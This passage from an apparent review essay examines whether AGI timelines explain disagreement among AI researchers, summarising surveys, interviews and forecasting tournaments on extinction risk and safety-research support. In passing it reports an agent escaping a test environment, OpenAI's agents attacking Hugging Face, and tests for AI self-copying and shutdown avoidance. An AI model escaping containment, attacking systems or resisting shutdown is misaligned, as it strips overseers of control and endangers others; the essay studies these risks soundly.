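Anonymous staff may be unrepresentative, and critics have long suspected that talk of dangerous power is advertising. But employees who own shares in these companies would lose money if the companies held back their best products, and their description matches what public incidents had already shown. An Anthropic spokesperson did not dispute the difficulty, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. The report also weakens Sacks's third premise. An unreleased version of Claude had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and similar scores among public models are weak evidence about the models companies have not released.

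Six days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

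Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is roughly how unsure a model is about the next word of a text. If a model gives the correct words probabilities of one-half and one-eighth, its perplexity is 4 (the square root of 2 × 8), as though it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity. However, much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on practical tasks, which could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

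The proposal does not depend on anyone's timeline. A limit based on whether people can still monitor their models would apply in 2027 or 2060, so Kokotajlo and Narayanan could both support it. A safety incident and OpenAI's commercial interest both help to explain the proposal. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. The pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and shared limits would put its rivals under the same constraint.

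### Who gets a hearing

In 2026 the executives who met with Trump had the most access, followed by the safety researchers whom senators invited. AI ethics researchers were less prominent, though Paul Ohm, a law professor known for his work on privacy, also spoke at the September hearing. Neither government had made bias one of its institute's main priorities again, and an accord about superintelligence did not clearly cover harms such as unfair loan decisions. Officials had gradually come to treat AI as a security problem, which helped researchers who study weapons, hacking and rogue agents.

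Some of the ethics community's arguments gained more influence than its researchers did. Kak had warned at Bletchley about leaving a few companies in charge, and by 2026 a former OpenAI employee was asking senators not to trust those companies to investigate themselves. Outside audits, a shared demand in 2023, had become part of a White House agreement. Forecasters were also worried about power. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

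The new proposals could also concentrate power further. Some of the people who spoke to Mills wanted companies to keep their strongest models in-house, which might protect the public from misuse but would give a few firms abilities that nobody else had. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they have not proposed a way to make that decision. The signatories of the 2023 letter would want to know who would take part in it.

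## What surveys show about timelines, values and support for safety research

Most of the people in these disputes were prominent, and many had taken a public position before anyone asked them for a forecast. Surveys also reach researchers who have never taken part in the public debate. If timelines explain the divide, researchers should want more safety work when they come to expect advanced AI sooner. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers much the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its results allow a rough check of this prediction.

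### Dates and support from 2016 to 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the three surveys:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years away at the time | 45 | 38 | 24 |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered the question about priority | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
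| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Support rose by 19 points while the forecast date barely moved, then by only 2 points while the date moved 13 years earlier. This pattern is roughly the opposite of what the timeline explanation predicts. With samples of this size, the first rise is far too large to be chance, but the true change in the second period could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8.

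The forecast wait for HLMI shortened by seven years between 2016 and 2022, even though the forecast date barely moved. It had shortened by another 14 years by 2023, but support for safety research hardly changed. A large majority already supported it by then, and the rest may have been harder to persuade.

The question about priority also asked how much society should prioritise safety research relative to how much it already did, and that baseline was changing. By October 2023 the pause letter and the extinction statement had appeared, and Britain was about to hold its summit at Bletchley Park. A researcher who wanted more safety work in 2022, and saw society start to provide it, had less reason to ask for more a year later. The share asking for more could therefore have stayed at 70% even if people wanted more safety research in total than they had in 2022.

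Respondents may also have become less worried about HLMI. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, though the median stayed at 5%. In the model from the first section, P rose while C may have fallen, which would keep their product closer to its earlier value.

Even if the two trends had matched perfectly, they could not show how individuals' views changed, because AI Impacts drew a new sample each time and averages can hide individual changes. Suppose ten researchers all expect HLMI in 2060, and five of them want more safety research. Six years later, two of the other five have shortened their timelines by twenty years and now support it too, while two of the original supporters have lengthened theirs by twenty years but still support it. The average date is still 2060 and support has risen from five to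 seven, so timelines appear irrelevant, even though shorter timelines led both new supporters to change their minds.

The 2047 date is an average that perhaps few people believe. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, and Grace and colleagues averaged the curves and found where the result crossed 50%. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. People asked when HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is probably still real, because both surveys used both wordings, and even the later of the two answers in 2023 was nearer than the combined answer in 2022.

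Another set of questions is more relevant to the old argument that safety work is premature. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Someone who expects HLMI in the 2040s, built with methods that do not exist yet, could consistently give all three answers, and so could someone who thinks other urgent problems are just as valuable to work on.

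### Who answered, and what they counted as safety

AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences to take its survey in 2022, and authors from five conferences and a journal in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list still left out FAccT and AIES, two AI ethics conferences. Ethics researchers could take part only if they had also published at one of the listed venues. The surveys therefore measure opinion in mainstream machine learning and cannot show whether forecasts separate the safety and ethics communities.

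Mitchell was invited but did not respond. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer because they get less email. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations did reply less often than average, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Overall, 15% of those contacted took part in 2023.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many came from a "doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because nobody had specified how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

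Asking people to assume that HLMI exists is a sensible way to separate their view of the danger from their timeline. Without that assumption, someone might give a low estimate because they think HLMI is safe or because they think it is unlikely to arrive. But the question makes little sense to someone who thinks HLMI is impossible, and van Erven was right that we learn little about what people have in mind from the probability of extinction they give.

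The 70% who wanted more safety research may have had quite different kinds of research in mind. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, rather than at improving its capabilities. In 2023, half of respondents saw an additional example about bias, which did not affect the results. When respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, the largest share (86%) thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A person who wants more research on deepfakes and none on AI takeover could therefore be among the 70%. The figure is good evidence that most machine learning researchers regard work on AI's risks as legitimate, but weaker evidence that they support the AI safety community's agenda.

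### Forecasts and attitudes in the same people

Interviews can link a person's forecast to their view of the danger. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large conferences. Three-quarters said during the interview that people would eventually build something like AGI. Of these, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% a date between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% a later date. Some of them gave more than one answer, and 28% of them gave a very wide range.

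Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five accepted it at some point in the conversation and 40 did not. Those who thought AGI would never come were less likely to accept it. Among the others, those who expected AGI within 50 years or after more than 200 were more likely to accept the argument than those in between, so acceptance did not rise steadily as the expected date got nearer. These groups were small, however.

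That pattern makes some sense, because the argument is about what an AGI would do, not when it will arrive. "Never" may be a different kind of answer from a late date, because someone who sees AI as a set of statistical tools may for that reason doubt both that AGI is possible and that AI could have dangerous goals.

Timelines seemed to matter more when Gates asked people whether they would work on alignment. The further away they thought AGI was, the less interested they were, and nobody who thought it would never come showed any interest. But about three-quarters of that last group have no recorded answer, which weakens this evidence. Gates tended to skip the question with people who rejected the premises, to avoid frustrating them.

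Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a selection of Gates's interviews to write nine statements about AI risk and asked AI researchers and engineers to rate them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

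Of the respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which is close to Ng's position in 2015. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both, since the figures add up to 119%. These people could be thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, such as attacks with AI-designed weapons. They may also think that researchers in general should be concerned about a risk they don't plan to work on themselves.

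The first statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, as Etzioni had done when he treated "more than 25 years" as "no threat". Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could agree or disagree with it. Field asked how soon respondents wanted people to build AGI but not when they expected it, so the survey cannot show how far their timelines explain their answers.

The other statements point to a disagreement about the nature of AI. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. Another group of beliefs also went together, including that advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These respondents disagree about how dangerous AGI would be once it arrives,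 and they would still disagree if they all expected it in the same year.

Safety researchers disagreed with the "too far away" statement much more strongly than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 1.86, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for people in industry. But they made up only 9.3% of the respondents, and their averages for all nine statements are exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. A group this small, drawn largely from one programme, can't represent the safety community.

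Field suspects that many sceptics have not come across the arguments. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

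Field gave each person one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions. Gates's interviews seem to have had more effect. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. A conversation lets a sceptic raise objections and hear replies, but people may also have overstated the effect to be polite to their interviewer.

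### Two groups who both expected powerful AI

The most direct test of the timeline explanation began with a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate risks to humanity and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, but neither persuaded the other much about extinction.

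In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results of this "adversarial collaboration".

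| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

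All the forecasts are medians. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

The sides barely moved towards each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the sceptics. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the sides moved so little, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

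They also did not disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough estimate of the risk if powerful AI arrives. This is 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, so the first is about 170 times the second. Adopting the concerned group's forecast for powerful AI would hardly have changed the sceptics' estimate of the risk. For these participants, this is strong evidence against the idea that people dismiss existential risk because they think AGI is more than a lifetime away. The sceptics may still have expected powerful AI later in the century than the concerned group did, which would have left less time before 2100 for anything to go wrong.

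The two groups did disagree greatly about how quickly events would unfold after powerful AI arrived. The concerned group expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Someone who expects humans to stay in control for centuries will see little chance of an AI takeover before 2100, but may see considerable danger later.

The forecasts for the next thousand years fit this explanation. The groups' probabilities of severe harm, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, were only ten percentage points apart. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium. Some of the agreement must come from counting milder disasters as well as extinction, so timing alone doesn't explain the groups' disagreement.

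This disagreement might be better described as one about speed. It resembles the dispute between *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence follows automated coding within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect society to absorb AI over decades. Learning that AGI will arrive in 2030 rather than 2060 would do little to bring the two sides closer unless it also changed their views on how quickly power would pass to AI afterwards. Some of the sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project listed the long gap the sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI dominance as something that still needed explaining.

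Participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured each one by how much the answer would change people's estimates. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some test a 20% chance of coming out positive. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% after a positive result and raise it to 29.7% after a negative one. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two new estimates average 25%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. The test is more useful the further either result would move her from 25%.

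One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group would be reassured if it did not. But on average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Better questions may exist, but the institute observed that a single question is unlikely to remove a large disagreement, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less.

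People often argue about progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy, but these were not strong cruxes. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or real cases of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations would move them, which fits the explanation based on standards of evidence. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind. Asking the same 22 people again would therefore be a cheap and informative experiment.

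Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the sceptics' resistance. One pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can cite the historical record. Another accepted this but replied that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records. Long arguments about the future do usually fail, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

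Many of the sceptics also thought their own low estimates of the risk were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of most people dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred and still agree that someone should work on it.

For both groups, whether their own peers would change their minds was also a very informative crux. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind is evidence that something important has happened, but it can also keep a whole group from changing its view while everyone waits for someone else to go first.

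The sample was tiny, and the institute chose people because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and the wider effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. The results explain what divided two unusual groups and may not apply to the average researcher, or to ethics researchers who object to estimating such probabilities.

### Believers in AGI who want to go faster

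In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) are among those who distrust such probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts framed its questions around extinction and treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, which left little room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. They analysed responses from 4,260 people found through papers on a large preprint server. Unlike the AI Impacts samples, theirs deliberately included social scientists who study AI.

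Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers' view of AI is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, and they describe the result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks.

The result shows that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry. But O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about fifty categories, which kept each category's share small. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4%, and few people would conclude that researchers don't care about either. Another 4% named alignment and control, which was a separate category from existential risk. The answers also don't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most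 about misinformation, because it is already happening.

Just over half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%).

Belief in AGI therefore went with both more enthusiasm and more fear. It probably makes the stakes seem larger, and whether a person then wants to speed up or slow down depends on how dangerous they think AGI is and what they hope to gain from it. The founders of Mechanize and the staff of MIRI are an extreme example of this split. Even among believers, about 95% named some other worry.

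O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so a respondent who expected it in 2300 could agree that it was inevitable as strongly as one who expected it in 2027. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

### Asking everyone about the same five years

One way to control for timelines is to ask everyone about the same short period. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause by late 2030.

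The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21%) and the centralisation of power (18%) had the highest probabilities. The first two are typical concerns of the safety community and the third is a typical concern of the ethics community, so when people consider the same few years, the two communities' concerns can't be clearly divided into near-term and long-term.

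Even with a fixed horizon, people's estimates of risk still depend on when they expect AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 will give different probabilities of a disaster by 2030, even if they agree about how dangerous AGI is. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues did not ask them when they expected AGI, so nobody can tell how much of this disagreement came from timelines.

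They distinguished disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence could settle how exposed a group is to some harm, which is mainly a factual question. Whether companies that provide computing power should be responsible for what others do with it is mainly a moral question. The experts mostly agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bear the greatest responsibility.

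A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction, so these probabilities can't be compared with the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration. Some experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew about, which are probably also the ones they worry about most. A similar selection effect may have made the safety experts look more alarmed in 2022.

### Following the same people over time

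The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey that can track how each person's forecasts change over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI meant AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming most of the panel does agree before 2100, the median date for AGI was 2050, and the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

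Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes the headline date earlier. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), which is roughly in 2057. This is an approximation because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but a seven-year difference is enough to matter when people compare forecasts.

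Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date, 2047. They also gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A general belief that AI will be slow or harmless therefore doesn't explain the low estimates of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022. They may still doubt that AI would kill everyone, since an event that kills 50 people is far from extinction. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

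The panel's greatest advantage is that it surveys the same people more than once. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that runs up to events as important as the rise of humans. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of all 264 participants raised their estimates by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Surveying new samples each time would not have shown most of these changes.

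### Values and timelines in the same people

None of these surveys asked the same people all three questions: when they expect AGI, what they value and which research they would support. AI Impacts asked for dates and for views on safety research, and has published the anonymised answers. If enough people received both questions, someone could use the answers to check whether people who gave earlier dates want more safety research, but not how values relate to either.

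*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, describes an attempt to understand researchers' values. On the arrival of AGI, however, the survey asked only whether it was inevitable. The 2026 survey of safety leaders connected forecast arrival dates with views on resources, but its respondents all came from one small community with broadly similar values.

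A better survey would use one definition of AGI and ask how likely it is to arrive by several dates, and how likely catastrophe is if it does. It would ask whether it is more important to prevent a definite harm to the worst-off people today or a small chance of extinction, and how much future generations should count. It would also ask who should make such decisions, because many ethics researchers object more to the power of donors and companies than to any estimate. Finally, it would ask people to divide a fixed budget between kinds of research, because asking whether society should do "more" is ambiguous.

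About 120 people would usually be enough for such a survey to detect a correlation as weak as the one between timelines and risk estimates among the safety leaders, though separating the effects of several beliefs would take more people. It would be harder to recruit from both FAccT and safety conferences, and to write questions that both groups consider fair.

The survey would also have to be repeated with the same people, because a single round could not show whether their forecasts had shaped their priorities or the reverse. For example, a researcher who distrusts AI companies may dismiss short timelines as marketing, and one who has built a career on preventing AI takeover may find it hard to accept that AGI is a century away.
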